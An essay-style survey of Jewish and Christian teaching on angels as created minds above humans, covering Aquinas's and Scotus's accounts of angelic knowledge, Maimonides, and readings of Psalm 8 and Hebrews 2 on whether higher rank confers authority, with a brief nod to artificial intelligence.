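# Angels and the rank of creatures as a precedent for created minds greater than human ones

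## What angels are and how they are said to exceed human minds

In Jewish and Christian teaching, angels are minds that God created, ranking by nature above humans and below God. Most medieval theologians thought they had no bodies. Angels appear in some of the oldest stories of the Hebrew Bible and are common in Jewish writings from the centuries before Christ. By the thirteenth century, university teachers in Paris were lecturing on how angels think, move and speak.

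Much of this writing concerns whether created minds greater than ours, if they exist, may rule us. Some theologians hold that angels govern humans under God. Others hold that angels serve humans, whom God will one day raise above the angels. Many Jewish teachers insist that no angel holds authority of its own, and some writers regard any rule by higher creatures as usurpation. A few recent authors have applied this much older argument to artificial intelligence.

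The disputants can easily misunderstand each other because "higher" has several meanings. Rank is a creature's place in the order of nature, judged by the powers God gave it. A mind that understands more has a higher rank than one that understands less, but higher rank implies nothing beyond this. A private who is cleverer than his sergeant must still obey him. Authority is a right to someone's obedience. It differs from a robber's power to compel and from an adviser's good judgement.

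Ministry means acting on or for humans at God's order, as a messenger or a guardian does. A creature can minister to one of lower rank as well as one of higher rank, just as a learned physician may sit all night beside an infant. Dominion, in its narrow sense, is the rule over other creatures that God gives to humans in Genesis 1 and Psalm 8, where the creatures listed are all animals. A commission is God's appointment of a creature to a task or office, which God can limit in time and the creature can abuse. Most parties to the dispute grant that angels rank above humans, at least in natural powers. They disagree about whether rank ever confers authority and, if it does not, how much authority comes with a commission.

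### From messengers to minds

The Hebrew word for angel, *mal'akh*, means messenger, and the biblical writers use it for both human and heavenly messengers. Abraham's three visitors in Genesis 18 look like men and eat his food. The angel who meets Hagar in the desert speaks as God in the first person, and Hagar believes she has seen God. Other beings surround God's throne or do his work, including the six-winged seraphim in Isaiah 6, the cherubim who bar the way back to Eden, and the "sons of God" who present themselves before him in Job. The writers show almost no interest in what these beings are made of or how they know things. Angels have names only in Daniel, one of the latest books, where two are called Gabriel and Michael.

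Most of the detailed lore about angels comes from Second Temple Judaism (late sixth century BCE to 70 CE). In 1 Enoch, a collection of Jewish visions, angels have names, ranks and charge of the stars, and a band of them called the Watchers come down to earth, take human wives and teach forbidden arts. In Jubilees, God makes the angels on the first day of creation and puts some of them in charge of fire, wind and snow. The angel Raphael in Tobit travels for weeks as a young man's companion, then explains that he only seemed to eat.

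The New Testament writers took over most of this. Gabriel announces the birth of Jesus, angels open prison doors for the apostles, and the letter to the Colossians lists thrones, dominions, principalities and powers. Hebrews 1:14 calls all angels ministering spirits. Two passing remarks, made well before anyone had a theory of angelic knowledge, indicate that it had gaps. Jesus says in Mark 13:32 that the angels do not know the day on which the world will end, and in 1 Peter 1:12 they long to look into things that Christian preachers have already announced to ordinary people.

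The theory of angels came from Greek philosophy. Aristotle had argued that the circling heavens need unmoved, immaterial movers, and readers of the Bible came to identify those movers with angels. Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish philosopher of the first century, identified the Greek daimons with the angels of Moses. Hurley (2024), in *Angels and Monotheism*, quotes Philo's warning that nobody should take this for a myth. Augustine wrote around 400 that "angel" names an office and "spirit" names a nature, which is close to the distinction between commission and rank. About a century later Pseudo-Dionysius, a Christian Platonist who wrote under the name of Dionysius, St Paul's convert at Athens, arranged the angels in nine orders from seraphim down to plain angels. He called this arrangement a hierarchy, a sacred order in which higher members pass knowledge and likeness to God down to lower ones.

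By then people thought of an angel as a mind that sometimes carries messages, and no longer simply as a messenger. The idea that angels have bodies lasted longer. In the eighth century, John of Damascus wrote that an angel is bodiless compared with us but bodily compared with God, and later theologians had to explain why this did not mean that angels have bodies.

### What kind of thing an angel is

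The fullest account of such a mind comes from Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), the Dominican friar whom Catholics call the Angelic Doctor. He devotes fifteen questions of his *Summa Theologiae* to the angels, including five on their intellect. In the first, *The Substance of Angels Considered Absolutely*, he argues that such creatures exist. An effect resembles its cause most fully when it shares the feature by which the cause acted, as when a hot thing makes other things hot. God makes things through intellect and will, so a universe that fully resembles its maker must contain creatures with intellect. Understanding cannot be the act of a body, because a body is always confined to the here and now and understanding is not. Aquinas concludes that some creatures have no body.

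This argument has a gap, because humans have intellects too. Aquinas himself held that no bodily organ does their understanding, so a universe with humans in it might already satisfy the requirement. William of Ockham's position looks safer. As Hurley notes, he treated the existence of angels as a matter of faith, whereas Aquinas thought that one could infer it from the idea of a perfect universe.

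Aquinas holds that angels have no matter of any kind. Avicebron, the eleventh-century Jewish philosopher Solomon ibn Gabirol, had argued that everything except God consists of form and matter, and that angels must therefore have a spiritual kind of matter. Aquinas answers that we understand a thing only by separating what it is from the matter it is in, and that whatever performs such an act must itself be free of matter. For him, an angel is a form that exists on its own, without matter. It still differs from God because it receives its existence, which is distinct from its nature, whereas in God the two are the same.

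Aquinas concludes from angels' lack of matter that each angel is its own kind. Two dogs share one form and differ because different matter carries it. Without matter, nothing would make them two. If whiteness existed apart from white things, there could be only one whiteness, and the same goes for each angelic form. So Gabriel and Michael differ in kind, as a dog differs from a horse. Aquinas also compares kinds to whole numbers, because adding or taking away a unit gives a different number. Each angel therefore has its own fixed rank, which is part of what it is.

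Many of his contemporaries rejected this. In 1277 the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned the proposition that, because intelligences have no matter, God cannot make several of the same kind. The Franciscan John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308) later held that God could make as many angels of a kind as he liked, each an individual without matter. *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*, a chapter in a handbook of Thomist theology, also attributes to Scotus the view that angels consist of form and an incorporeal matter, since any creature must have some unfilled capacity. Thomists reply that the difference between an angel's nature and its existence already provides that capacity. The attribution is doubtful, because historians now generally credit *De rerum principio*, the treatise under Scotus's name that most plainly teaches spiritual matter, to another Franciscan, Vital du Four.

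### How an angel thinks

A human learns what a tree is by seeing trees. The senses take in particular trees, the imagination keeps their images, and the intellect draws from the images what it is to be a tree. Aquinas calls the resulting likeness a *species*, which roughly means "idea." He holds that only God knows all things through his own nature. An angel, like a human, needs ideas, because its intellect is open to everything that exists but its own nature is one limited kind of thing and does not contain the rest.

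An angel, however, does not get its ideas from things. Aquinas gives two reasons. An angel has no senses or imagination, so it could not take even the first step by which humans turn a seen tree into an understood one. It also has no need to, because God gave it its ideas together with its nature. Its knowledge of natural things was therefore complete from the start, whereas human minds start empty and fill gradually. Aquinas illustrates this from the astronomy of his day, in which heavenly bodies had their full perfection at once and earthly matter took on different forms over time. His argument depends little on this astronomy, since it is mainly about bodies and souls. A soul that learned nothing through its body would have been joined to it for no purpose, and an angel has no body to learn through. Because an angel does not learn from things, distance makes no difference to what it knows,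 and it goes to a place only to act there.

How an angel uses its ideas differs just as much from how we use ours. A student can learn Euclid's axioms in a morning and need months to find out what follows from them. An angel that knew the axioms would see the theorems in them at once. Aquinas says we reason step by step because our intellectual light is feeble, which is why he calls humans "rational" and angels "intellectual". He thus ranks reasoning, which most people would count among the best things a mind can do, below immediate understanding. Angels can follow a syllogism, but they learn nothing from it because they already see the conclusion in the premises.

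The same holds for simple statements. A human joins a subject to a predicate, as in "whales are mammals", because he does not see everything that belongs to a whale when he first grasps what it is. An angel that grasps what a whale is thereby knows all that one could truly affirm or deny of its nature.

Even so, an angel can think at once only of what falls under a single idea, and it has to pass from one idea to the next. Its thoughts therefore follow one another in a kind of time. It can also know something without thinking about it, as a sleeping mathematician still knows mathematics. The good angels' vision of God is an exception. In the Word, God's own knowledge of what he makes, they see many things in a single act that never lapses. Augustine had called this morning knowledge, and called the angels' knowledge of creatures in their own natures evening knowledge. The good angels refer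 evening knowledge back to God in praise. An angel that rested in the creature instead would turn towards night, which is one way of describing what the fallen angels did.

Angels also differ among themselves, and a mind ranks higher if it needs fewer ideas. God knows everything through one thing, his own essence. Aquinas reasons that the closer a mind is to God, the fewer ideas it needs to understand the same things, and the more each idea takes in. He finds a trace of this among humans, some of whom cannot grasp a truth until someone explains every detail, while others understand a great deal from a few words.

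Aquinas's replies to two objections make this claim clearer. The first objection is that general knowledge is usually poorer than detailed knowledge, since someone who knows of a man only that he is an animal knows little about him. Aquinas replies that this person knows only a general fact, whereas the higher angel knows all the particulars through one general means. The second objection is that one idea seems unable to be an accurate likeness of many different things. He replies that a richer thing can stand for several poorer ones, as human prudence covers everything that appears separately as boldness in the lion and wariness in the fox. The example shows that something can contain several others in a higher form, but it does not quite show that one could work out the lion and the fox in full detail from prudence alone, as the angel would have to do.

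Readers of Aquinas disagree over whether angels think as humans do, only better, or in a different way. *Embodied vs. Non-Embodied Modes of Knowing in Aquinas* discusses a reading on which intellects with and without bodies engage in the same activity, the difference being that the human intellectual light is weak and the angelic light full. Aquinas's account of reasoning favours that reading, but his account of where ideas come from fits it less well. However strong a human intellect became, it would still have to gather ideas through the senses, whereas an angel has them from the beginning. The question affects how far a human could ever check an angel's word, because a human could hope to catch up with an angel that thought in the same way, only better.

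### What an angel does not know and cannot do

For all this, Aquinas sets firm limits, and he draws them where something depends on God alone or on a free will.

Aquinas holds that angels have limited knowledge of the future, and that how well they know an event depends on how it follows from its causes. They know for certain the events that follow necessarily, such as tomorrow's sunrise. They can only conjecture about events that follow in most cases, as a doctor does about a patient, though they conjecture far better than the doctor because they understand more causes and understand them more deeply. They do not foresee chance events at all. They also cannot be certain of future free acts, because a free act does not follow necessarily from anything an angel can inspect. Knowing the future as it is in itself would require having all of time present at once, which only God's eternity makes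 possible.

Angels' knowledge of thoughts is also limited. An angel can learn much about a person's feelings from the face, the pulse and bodily changes too slight for a doctor to notice. It can know what is passing through the imagination so far as the body is involved, and it can see which ideas another angel has. But which of those ideas someone is considering depends on the will, and only God knows what is in the will. Aquinas's reason is that a rational creature is subject only to God, who alone can work within it.

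That reason limits what angels can do as well as what they can know. If the human will is open only to God, an angel that rules humans must do so from outside, through what it tells them and what it does to their bodies and surroundings. Aquinas still gives angels a large part in governing human affairs, but he rules out direct control of the will, which would be the most complete kind.

Angels also cannot know the mysteries of grace, such as God's decision to become man, through their natural knowledge. These mysteries depend purely on God's will, and an angel that cannot read another angel's private thoughts can hardly read God's. Even the highest angels learn of them only as God reveals them, and then pass them on to lower angels. Medieval writers called this illumination, the act by which a higher mind strengthens or informs a lower one.

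Aquinas holds that an angel cannot be wrong about the natures of things. Humans err when they piece a definition together and fit the parts badly, but an angel understands a nature without piecing anything together. However, an angel cannot learn from a thing's nature alone what God may do beyond the course of nature. Good angels allow for this and withhold judgement, whereas a demon that sees a dead man may conclude that he will never rise. The demon understands the corpse's nature perfectly but errs by taking natural knowledge for the whole of knowledge, which Aquinas attributes to a perverted will. On his account, therefore, a vastly superior intellect does not protect against this kind of mistake.

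Finally, no angel can create. Some philosophers, including Avicenna, had taught that the highest intelligence produces the next, which produces the one below it, and so on. Aquinas rejects this earlier in the *Summa*, in question 45, because to create is to make something from nothing, and every creature acts on something that already exists. Even a creature that God used as a tool would need material on which to do its part. An angel can move and arrange what exists, but it did not make the world or humans, so it has no claim on us as our maker.

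### Can a higher mind learn from the world?

The hardest part of Aquinas's theory is explaining how an angel, whose ideas are all general, can know a particular person. Aquinas has to explain this because angels guard individual people, and they could not guard people they did not know. He also rejects the view that an angel works out individuals from general causes. That would be like an astronomer calculating an eclipse, who knows that one is due but has to look up to know that it is happening now.

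Aquinas answers that the angel's ideas can represent individuals because they come from God, who causes both the matter and the form of each thing. He adds that a higher power does by one means what lower powers do by several, so an angel's intellect alone does what humans need both intellect and senses to do. This second argument gives a reason to expect that angels know individuals, but it doesn't explain how they do.

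Scotus thought that the theory could not work without some learning from things. He accepted that God gives angels ideas at their creation, but objected that an idea represents its object in the same way whether or not the object exists. An angel might have perfect ideas of Socrates and of sitting, and still be unable to tell from them whether Socrates is sitting now. God could not have built the answer into the ideas, because it would become false as soon as Socrates stood up. The angel has to get the fact from Socrates, through what Scotus calls intuitive cognition, a direct awareness of a thing as present and existing. Scotus also denied that learning from things is beneath an angel, because the power to do so is good and a higher mind should not lack it.

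Aquinas had met a version of this difficulty, and he answered that the change takes place in the thing. The angel has held the idea all along. When the thing comes to exist, it acquires a nature that matches the idea, and from then on the angel knows it. This explains why angels know the present but not the future. But it also means that the angel comes to know something new although nothing new has reached its mind, which is hard to make sense of. Scotus has the more believable account of facts that change from hour to hour. His account also makes the superior mind less remote, since his angels can be ignorant of a plain fact until they look.

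### Persons or principles

Two generations before Aquinas, the Jewish philosopher and jurist Moses Maimonides (1138–1204) had connected angels with Aristotle differently, by identifying the angels of the Bible with Aristotle's separate intellects, which are minds apart from all matter. Maimonides held that God created them, whereas Aristotle thought them eternal. His argument, in the second part of the *Guide of the Perplexed*, begins with the heavens. Earth falls and fire rises until each reaches its place and stops, but a heavenly sphere turns forever, so no simple natural tendency can explain its motion. The sphere must have a soul that moves it. It must also have an intellect, because it moves out of desire for something it conceives. It desires to imitate a separate intellect. Maimonides counts ten of these, one for each sphere and a last one, the Active Intellect, which gives forms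 to earthly matter and brings human minds from the capacity to know to actual knowledge.

Maimonides then widens the word "angel" to cover anything that carries out God's order, including prophets, the elements and the forces in living things. He writes that a pious man will admire God's power if told that God sends an angel of fire into the womb to shape the child, but will be appalled if told that the angel is a formative force God placed in the seed. Maimonides thinks the second account shows the greater power. According to the scholar Menachem Kellner, whom Hurley quotes, the only meaning Maimonides refuses to give the word is an independent, lasting being whom God sends on missions and whom humans can see.

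Aquinas reported this position in *The Substance of Angels Considered Absolutely*, attributing it to "Rabbi Moses". He objects that the biblical writers do not use "angel" for the powers of things without reason. He also argues that the number of heavenly motions cannot determine the number of angels. In Daniel's vision thousands of thousands serve God, far more than the spheres require, and immaterial minds do not exist for the sake of bodies, because a purpose is nobler than whatever serves it.

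Maimonides is more convincing than Aquinas on the meaning of the word "angel". Psalm 104:4, which Aquinas reads in Latin as "He makes His angels spirits", can equally mean in Hebrew that God makes the winds his messengers, and Maimonides cites it in that sense. His count of the angels is less defensible, because it depended on celestial spheres that do not exist. The disagreement also affects what it could mean for angels to rule. An intellect that keeps a sphere turning, or a force that shapes an embryo, governs without commanding anyone, whereas it makes sense to ask whether a person owes obedience to a guardian who knows their name.

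### The decline of the subject

Maimonides interpreted some angels as forces, but he never doubted that the word named something real. Most modern scholars doubt or deny that it does. Historians usually attribute this decline in belief to seventeenth-century physics, which had no place for angelic movers, and to Protestant distrust of anyone who stood between the believer and God. Protestant writers of that century invented the joke about angels dancing on the head of a pin. Hurley accepts much of this history but dates the low point to the early twentieth century. He points out that the mathematician John Dee recorded long conversations with angels, and that Descartes drew on what Aquinas and Scotus wrote about angels for his account of the human mind.

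Hurley's main complaint is that "angelology has collapsed into anthropology" since then, with scholars studying angels as symbols of human desires, fears and ideologies. He cites Henry Mayr-Harting's 1997 inaugural lecture as professor of ecclesiastical history at Oxford, in which Mayr-Harting argued that whether angels are real hardly matters compared with their function in a story. Hurley replies that theologians wanted angels to bring humans closer to something greater than themselves, which a projection of human wishes cannot do. He also argues that angels are not a convenient fiction to people who believe in them. If angels are real, they act in the world, and changing one's beliefs about them requires changing one's beliefs about God and human responsibility.

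Hurley describes Augustine and Aquinas correctly, and his account is a useful warning against reading them as if they were writing in code about human society. But it gives unbelievers no reason to believe in angels, and he is too quick to treat scholars who set aside the question of whether angels exist as if they had answered it. He also concedes that Locke, Kant and Leibniz used angels as thought experiments, and much of the argument over rule works in the same way. An unbeliever can use an imaginary angel to ask whether greater intelligence gives a right to command, but not to ask whether God has in fact appointed angels over nations.

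Theologians also neglect angels when they write about politics. Elizabeth Klein, whom Hurley quotes, observes that those who turn to Augustine's *City of God* for guidance about the modern state seldom mention its angels and demons, although Augustine says these beings founded the two cities and still live in them alongside humans.

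## Psalm 8 and Hebrews 2 on humans made lower than the angels

Christian claims about humans' rank relative to angels come largely from one line of Psalm 8 and its interpretation in the letter to the Hebrews several centuries later. Psalm 8, a short hymn that begins and ends with the same praise of God's name, places humans just below heaven and gives them rule over the earth. Hebrews, an anonymous Greek work of the first century addressed to Christians who were suffering for their faith, promises humans more than that. Scholars still disagree about what its writer thought humans had to begin with.

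### Psalm 8 line by line

After looking at the moon and stars, the psalmist asks in verse 4 (verse 5 in Hebrew Bibles, which count the heading as a verse) why God should think about humans at all. Guthrie and Quinn (2006), in *A Discourse Analysis of the Use of Psalm 8:4–6 in Hebrews 2:5–9*, note that his word for humans, *enosh*, usually stresses their frailty and mortality. The parallel phrase "son of man" simply means a human being. Later Jewish writers mostly quoted the question to show how little humans matter, and some rabbis had angels ask it when objecting to the creation of humans.

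The psalmist answers in verse 5 that God made humans "a little lower than" *elohim* and crowned them with glory and honour. *Elohim* is plural in form and can mean the God of Israel, some other god, or gods and heavenly beings in general. Translators have never agreed on which it means here. The Septuagint, the Greek translation that Jews made in the last centuries before Christ, has "angels", and so do the Aramaic and Syriac versions. The later Greek translators Aquila, Symmachus and Theodotion wrote "God". Jerome's translation from the Hebrew also has "God", but the psalter in the Latin Vulgate, also associated with him, comes from the Greek and has "angels". TIPs' *Translation commentary on Psalm 8:5*, a guide for Bible translators, also lists modern versions that have "a god", including the New English Bible.

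Psalms: Layer by Layer's *The Meaning of אֱלֹהִים in Psalm 8:6* gives arguments for and against translating the word as "God". In favour of "God", the line recalls Genesis 1:26–27, where God makes humans in his own image, and biblical poets usually ascribe glory and honour to God himself. But the psalmist is speaking to God, so "You have made them lower than God" would switch from "you" to "God" within a single clause. Hebrew poets often switch this way between clauses, but not normally within one. Some commentators add that a poet who has just marvelled at the distance between God and humans would hardly call it small.

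Psalms: Layer by Layer therefore prefers to translate *elohim* as "heavenly beings", a class that includes both God and the angels. This also fits Genesis, where most scholars think God is speaking to his heavenly court when he says "Let us make". "Angels" is harder to defend as a strict translation because most dictionaries of biblical Hebrew do not list it as a meaning of *elohim*, though one dictionary does for Psalm 97:7. The commentator Bruce Waltke considers the Greek translation, "angels", a fair interpretation because angels belong to the class that *elohim* covers.

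The choice of translation changes where humans rank. If the word means "God", humans come next after God, and the psalmist mentions no creature above them. If it means "angels", at least one order of creatures stands in between. "Heavenly beings" also leaves room for creatures above humans, without describing them. The later Christian picture of humans as just below the angels depends on a choice that Jewish translators made before Christianity, which the Hebrew allows but does not require.

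Two nineteenth-century commentators disagreed about the respect in which Psalm 8 makes humans lower. Ernst Hengstenberg thought the psalmist could not be comparing humans with angels, because the psalm celebrates human sovereignty over the earth and angels have no such sovereignty. His argument assumes that the comparison concerns rule. Franz Delitzsch thought it concerned nature, since God and the angels are spirit, whereas humans are material and therefore mortal. Delitzsch's reading is more convincing, because the psalmist turns to ruling only in the next verse.

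In verse 6, God gives humans dominion over the works of his hands and puts all things under their feet. According to TIPs, putting something under a person's feet means making that person its ruler. Verses 7 and 8 list what humans rule: sheep and oxen, wild animals, birds, fish, and whatever else passes through the sea, which may include the sea monsters of Genesis 1:21. The list does not include angels or other humans.

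In Psalm 8, God makes humans lower than the heavenly beings and gives them dominion over the earth. The psalmist does not present this dominion as a reward for intelligence or any other human quality. But he does not place humans over higher creatures either, since every creature he lists as under their rule ranks below them. To find human rule over angels in the psalm, a reader has to take "all things" to include more than the creatures listed.

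*A Little Lower than Elohim?*, a conference paper for the Evangelical Theological Society, argues from the Hebrew that human rule might extend to heaven and those who live there, because the heavens are the work of God's fingers in verse 3 and humans rule the works of his hands in verse 6. The paper also takes the verb usually translated "made lower" to mean "diminished", and contrasts it with the two verbs that follow. On this reading, God diminished humans but is crowning them and making them rule, as if their rise were still under way. Verses 3 and 6 do echo each other, but the subjects listed in verses 7 and 8 are all animals, from cattle to fish, with no heavenly beings among them.

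### The argument of Hebrews 1–2

The writer of Hebrews begins (1:1–4) by saying that God has now spoken through a Son, whom he has made heir of all things. After making purification for sins, the Son sat down at God's right hand and so became superior to the angels. Seven quotations from Scripture follow (1:5–13). *‘Somewhere Someone Testified’* (Cole 2024) points out that the writer treats all seven as God the Father's speech. God calls the Son his son, which he never called any angel, and orders the angels to worship him. The writer describes the angels' position with Psalm 104:4, the line about winds and messengers that Maimonides and Aquinas later read so differently. The last quotation is Psalm 110:1, in which God invites the Son to sit at his right hand until God makes the Son's enemies his footstool.

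Hebrews concludes in 1:14 that all angels are "ministering spirits" whom God sends to serve those who will inherit salvation. The verse does not show that angels rank below the people they serve, since a creature can serve another of lower rank.

After warning readers not to neglect what the Son has said (2:1–4), Hebrews says that God "did not subject the coming world" to angels (2:5). The Greek word for "world" is *oikoumene*, the inhabited earth with its peoples, so the verse concerns who will rule people as well as land and sea. Readers have often inferred that the present world is under angels, though Hebrews does not say so. It does say that the message angels delivered, meaning the law of Moses, was binding (2:2).

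Hebrews then quotes Psalm 8 from the Septuagint, which has the word "angels". The quotation omits the clause that sets humans over the works of God's hands, although many manuscripts of Hebrews include it, and ends before the psalm lists the animals. This leaves "all things" without the list, and Hebrews insists that God left nothing outside it. Hebrews thus applies the psalm's words about human rule over animals to the government of the world to come, from which it has just excluded the angels.

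Hebrews acknowledges the obvious objection that "we do not yet see everything" under human control (2:8). Its readers already had reason to know this, since some had lost their property and seen friends in prison (10:32–34). 2 Esdras 6, a Jewish text from roughly the same period, makes the same complaint. It recalls that God set Adam over all his works and asks why God's people do not possess the world if he made it for them. Hebrews replies that "we do see Jesus", who was lower than the angels for a while and is now crowned with glory and honour because he suffered death (2:9).

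The rest of the chapter explains how this helps other people. Jesus is leading "many sons and daughters" to glory (2:10), and to do so he had to share their flesh and blood. Through his death he breaks the power of the devil (2:14). The writer adds that Jesus came to help Abraham's descendants, not angels (2:16).

Much of this depends on whether the Greek phrase *brachy ti* in the quotation means "a little", which would describe a permanent place in the order of creatures, or "for a little while", which would describe a temporary condition. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Hebrews 2:7* interprets the psalmist as meaning degree but the writer of Hebrews as more interested in time, because he goes on to contrast a past in which Jesus was lower with a present in which he wears a crown. Guthrie and Quinn agree, since the argument does not depend on how far below the angels Jesus was. The opening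 chapter of Hebrews also supports this reading, because if taking his seat at God's right hand made the Son superior to angels, he cannot still be slightly below them.

### Jesus alone, or humanity too?

That condition has clearly ended for Jesus. Whether it will end for other humans depends partly on whom the writer thought the psalm was about. The Greek has a singular "him" throughout, and English translators have to choose how to read it. Biblia's *Hebrews 2:5–12*, which follows the New Revised Standard Version, has "we do not yet see everything in subjection to them", meaning humans. Biblia's *Hebrews 2:5–8*, from the NET Bible, keeps "him" and "son of man", which lets a reader think of Jesus from the start.

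Guthrie and Quinn argue that the writer of Hebrews means Jesus from 2:5 onwards. Psalm 110 and Psalm 8 both describe subjection under someone's feet, and Jewish interpreters often joined passages that shared a phrase. The coming world "about which we are speaking" therefore points back to the Son's enthronement at the end of chapter 1. The two psalms also seem to conflict, because the enemies in Psalm 110 are still to be defeated, whereas in Psalm 8 God has already subjected all things. On this view, the words "not yet" in Hebrews 2:8 reconcile them: the Son already has complete authority, but we can't yet see its full effect. Guthrie and Quinn add that by this date "son of man" would have made most Christians think of Jesus, though they do not claim that the writer chose the psalm for that reason.

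Maston (2021), in *What is Man?*, defends a similar view based on the narrative structure. He finds three stages in the psalm and argues that Jesus goes through all three, while believers in Hebrews 2:10–18 go through only two. The missing stage appears to be dominion, which would mean that the writer promises humans glory but not universal rule, at least not in this chapter.

Cole draws the opposite conclusion from the writer's odd introduction to the psalm, "someone has testified somewhere". Cole argues that the writer knew where the words came from. The writer is similarly vague in 4:4 about a verse from the start of Genesis, which he almost certainly recognised, and Philo sometimes uses vague introductions when he wants to apply a statement beyond its original setting. Cole thinks "somewhere" makes the psalm a statement about humans in every age, while "someone" keeps the audience from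 hearing it as the Son's speech to the Father, as the surrounding quotations would otherwise encourage them to do. In Cole's account, the writer first presents the psalm as a description of humanity and then Jesus as the human who fulfils it.

Cole's reading explains more of the passage. Guthrie and Quinn show that the writer has the Son in mind throughout, but this does not exclude a reference to other humans, and they accept that the psalm's original reference to humanity remains in the background. The order of verses 8 and 9 also counts against their reading. The writer says that we do not yet see everything subject to "him", and then that we do see Jesus. If "him" already meant Jesus, one would expect the name to come before the pronoun. Neither reading has angels ruling the coming world. The two differ over whether humans rule it in their own right, with Jesus as the first to do so,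 or only by sharing in his rule.

### Compton's reading: humans lost a place above the angels

If the psalm is about humanity, the line about being lower than angels could describe either how God created humans or what happened to them afterwards. Few commentators have asked which. Compton (2024), in *Made Lower than Angels*, thinks the writer of Hebrews meant what happened afterwards. He argued in a 2015 book that the psalm could be read this way, and he now thinks this is the best reading of Hebrews 2, though he admits that few scholars share it. His case has four steps.

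He first argues from the order of verses 8 and 9 that the psalm describes humanity. He also notes that Jesus died "for everyone" (2:9) and that many others are on their way to glory. He adds that the writer of Hebrews took the psalm as a reflection on Genesis 1–2. Elsewhere in the letter, the writer tends to quote later texts that look back to earlier ones, such as Psalm 95, a poem about Israel's years in the wilderness.

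Next, Compton argues that the psalm does not describe human life as it is now. The words "not yet" in Hebrews 2:8 show that humans still lack the dominion it describes. They must also lack the glory, because Jesus received his only after he died and other humans are still waiting for theirs.

The third step is that the psalm describes the human future. The writer says that we do not "yet" see universal human rule. If he were only lamenting something lost, he would have needed to say "no longer". He also places that rule in the world to come. Since Jesus' enthronement raises him above the angels in chapter 1, the same enthronement must do so in chapter 2. Humans can therefore expect glory, dominion and a place above the angels.

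Finally, Compton argues that this future restores something humans once had. Jesus gained his crown "because he suffered death", and he died for others. In Hebrews such a death is a sacrifice that removes sin, in this case the sin of others, so sin must have kept humans from what the psalm promises. This most obviously began when Adam and Eve disobeyed God in Genesis 3, and the devil whom Jesus defeats in Hebrews 2:14 is the being whom Jews and Christians identified with the serpent. God originally gave humans glory and dominion, which they forfeited, and Compton infers that they lost a place above the angels in the same way. On his reading the line means that "because of sin, God made humans lower than angels", although only for a while.

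Inferring rank from glory and dominion depends on comparing the original human state with the restored one. The table shows Compton's version beside the usual one, both as he presents them.

| | At creation | After the fall | Restored through Jesus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place relative to angels (Compton) | Above | Below | Above |
| Place relative to angels (usual reading) | Below | Still below | Above |
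| Glory (both) | Crowned | Not crowned | Crowned |
| Dominion (both) | Full | Diminished | Full |

In three of the rows, humans begin with something good, lose it and get it back. The usual reading of their place among creatures does not fit this pattern. If restoration meant a return to the beginning, humans would again be lower than the angels, yet Jesus is above the angels. It is also hard to see how humans could have lost a lower rank in the fall, or how anyone could have noticed if the fall merely made that rank last longer. Compton argues that it does not help to say the end improves on the beginning, because glory and dominion improve by becoming permanent, while a move from below the angels to above them reverses the original rank.

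Greene (2024) argues in *For a Little While Lower than the Angels* that the Greek verb in Hebrews' quotation of Psalm 8 means "to diminish", not "to create at a lesser status". If so, the writer of Hebrews may have had God's judgement on the first sin in mind. Greene also argues that the line means the same thing for Jesus as for other humans. He disagrees with scholars who think it describes a humiliation for Jesus and an honour for everyone else. On his reading, both are below the angels for a time, and Jesus has already risen above the angels.

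### The usual reading: a low place for a time

Most interpreters think God created humans below the angels. Ligonier (2020), a Reformed teaching ministry, gives the common version, in which humans had less power and less visible glory than angels even before the fall, but God still gave them the earth to rule. Readers who take *brachy ti* as a length of time can add that God meant the arrangement to be temporary. Compton himself notes that Cyril of Alexandria read the phrase this way as early as the fifth century.

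Compton's table looks less damaging if we distinguish the gifts it lists, glory and dominion, from the limit, a low place. If a father replaces his daughter's stolen bicycle and also ends her early bedtime, it doesn't follow that she used to stay up late. The writer of Hebrews could likewise think that Jesus recovers the human gifts and also removes the human limit.

The letter as a whole favours this, because its writer keeps promising more than people had before. Jesus is a better priest and brings a better covenant. Compton replies that these improve on the religion of Moses, and that the writer need not have expected a similar improvement on Eden. He thinks the "rest" of chapter 4 and the unshakeable kingdom of chapter 12 might only make permanent what Adam and Eve already enjoyed. This is possible, but the "rest" fits his view awkwardly. Cole reads it as God's own rest in heaven, which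 began when creation was complete and which God has invited people to enter ever since. If humans had something higher to reach from the first week of the world, they may also have had a higher rank to reach.

The Greek verb supports Compton's reading, but not decisively. It fits Jesus exactly, since he did come down from a higher place. The Hebrew verb behind it can also mean to cause someone to lack something. In Ecclesiastes 4:8 it describes a man who works without end and deprives himself of pleasure, which he need not have enjoyed before. Compton could fairly answer that the writer of Hebrews was reading Greek. But that writer never says in the letter that Adam stood above the angels. Compton infers this by making the rows of the table match, so the usual reading seems more likely.

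"Lower" could refer to mortality or to having a body. In another study, Ligonier explains that becoming human put Christ below the angels because it made him able to die, and angels do not die. If "lower" means mortal, Compton's view is somewhat more plausible, since in Genesis death is a consequence of sin. Losing immortality would explain how humans fell below the angels, but it would not show that they had ever been above them. If "lower" means having a body, as Delitzsch thought, humans were lower from the start. Neither account makes the first humans cleverer than angels, and in Aquinas's order of natures an embodied mind that learns through its senses would still rank below an angel. The higher place in Compton's reading must therefore be one of honour or office.

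The two readings give different reasons for any subordination of humans to higher creatures. On the usual reading, it is a stage in which humans learn, like an apprenticeship. Angels would have been above humans for a time even if nobody had sinned, and this would have been good for humans. On Compton's reading, it is a penalty for sin. The arrangement may still be just, since God imposed it, but it was not part of how he first made the world. On both readings the low place is temporary, so neither gives angels a permanent claim over humans.

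### Paul on the powers and the judgement of angels

Paul had used the psalm in a similar way, probably before Hebrews was written. In 1 Corinthians 15:24–28 he describes the end of history, when Christ does away with "every rule and every authority and power" and hands the kingdom over to God the Father. Christ must reign until all his enemies, the last of which is death, are under his feet. Paul alludes here to Psalm 110:1, and two verses later he quotes Psalm 8:6, that God has put all things under his feet. Guthrie and Quinn point out that the same two psalms appear together in Ephesians 1:20–22, so the combination was probably an early Christian tradition that the writer of Hebrews inherited.

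Paul's "all things" thus includes death and the powers, whereas the psalm lists animals such as sheep and oxen. By the powers he probably means angelic beings, whether or not he also means human governments, because his names for them resemble the list in Colossians and the parallel passage in Ephesians sets Christ above such powers in heaven. It is less clear whether he means good angels. He calls those whom Christ defeats "enemies", which suggests rebels, but he also writes "every rule", which could include good angels. Some medieval commentators concluded that both angels and humans will stop governing others.

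Paul then adds that "all things" plainly does not include God, who did the subjecting. When everything else is subject to the Son, the Son will subject himself to the Father, "so that God may be all in all". In this passage, even Christ reigns only until his task is complete, and then he hands the kingdom back to the Father.

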